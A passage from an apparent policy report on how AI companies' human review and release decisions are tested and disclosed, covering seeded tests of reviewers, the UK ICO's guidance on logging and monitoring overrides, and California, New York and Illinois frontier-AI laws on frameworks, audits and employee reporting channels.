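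The company would have to say what it counts as one submission and who ran the tests. It shouldn't publish the planted items, since reviewers could learn to recognise them. Publishing a low hit rate could also encourage attackers. Roth accepted that the TSA was justified in classifying its test results, and an AI company could have good reason to delay publishing a weakness until it had fixed it. But that doesn't justify keeping the number of submissions or reversals secret.

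### What regulators require

The ICO asks for much of the same information, but mostly as internal records. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* says that a key part of monitoring risk is analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may legally count as solely automated.

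In *Human review*, part of a toolkit for audits, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them, document how they sample decisions for testing and what error rate they will tolerate, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and report test results to senior management. It also suggests, as an option rather than an expectation, "mystery shopping", a kind of seeded test in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

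Audits can't replace reviews of individual cases. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a consultation draft, says that spot checks don't satisfy a person's right to have someone look again at an automated decision about them. The draft also tells organisations to record how the reviewer reconsidered the decision and to monitor how often such reviews change the decision.

American state laws on the most capable AI models require more publication but address refusals less. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. When they deploy one, they must publish a report that includes any general restrictions on its use, a summary of their risk assessments and the extent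 to which outsiders were involved.

The restrictions correspond to part of the "conditions" line in the table. But deployment triggers the report, so a developer that refuses to release a model doesn't have to publish a report on it. The developer must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. These summaries might mention a model that it never released, but the law exempts them from public records requests.

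New York's law and the Illinois law signed in July 2026 have similar core requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists them as a published framework, transparency reports, reports of serious incidents and registration with the state. The summary mentions no duty to count submissions, refusals or reversals.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. An auditor could meet the requirement by confirming that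 a release board met and signed the right forms, but could also test the board by planting faults in a file and checking whether the board finds them.

Illinois also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, update them on progress every month, and send a summary to officers and directors every quarter. This process comes closest to a record of what happened to each objection. Directors could see whether managers had fixed a fault, but the law firm doesn't mention any duty to publish the summaries.
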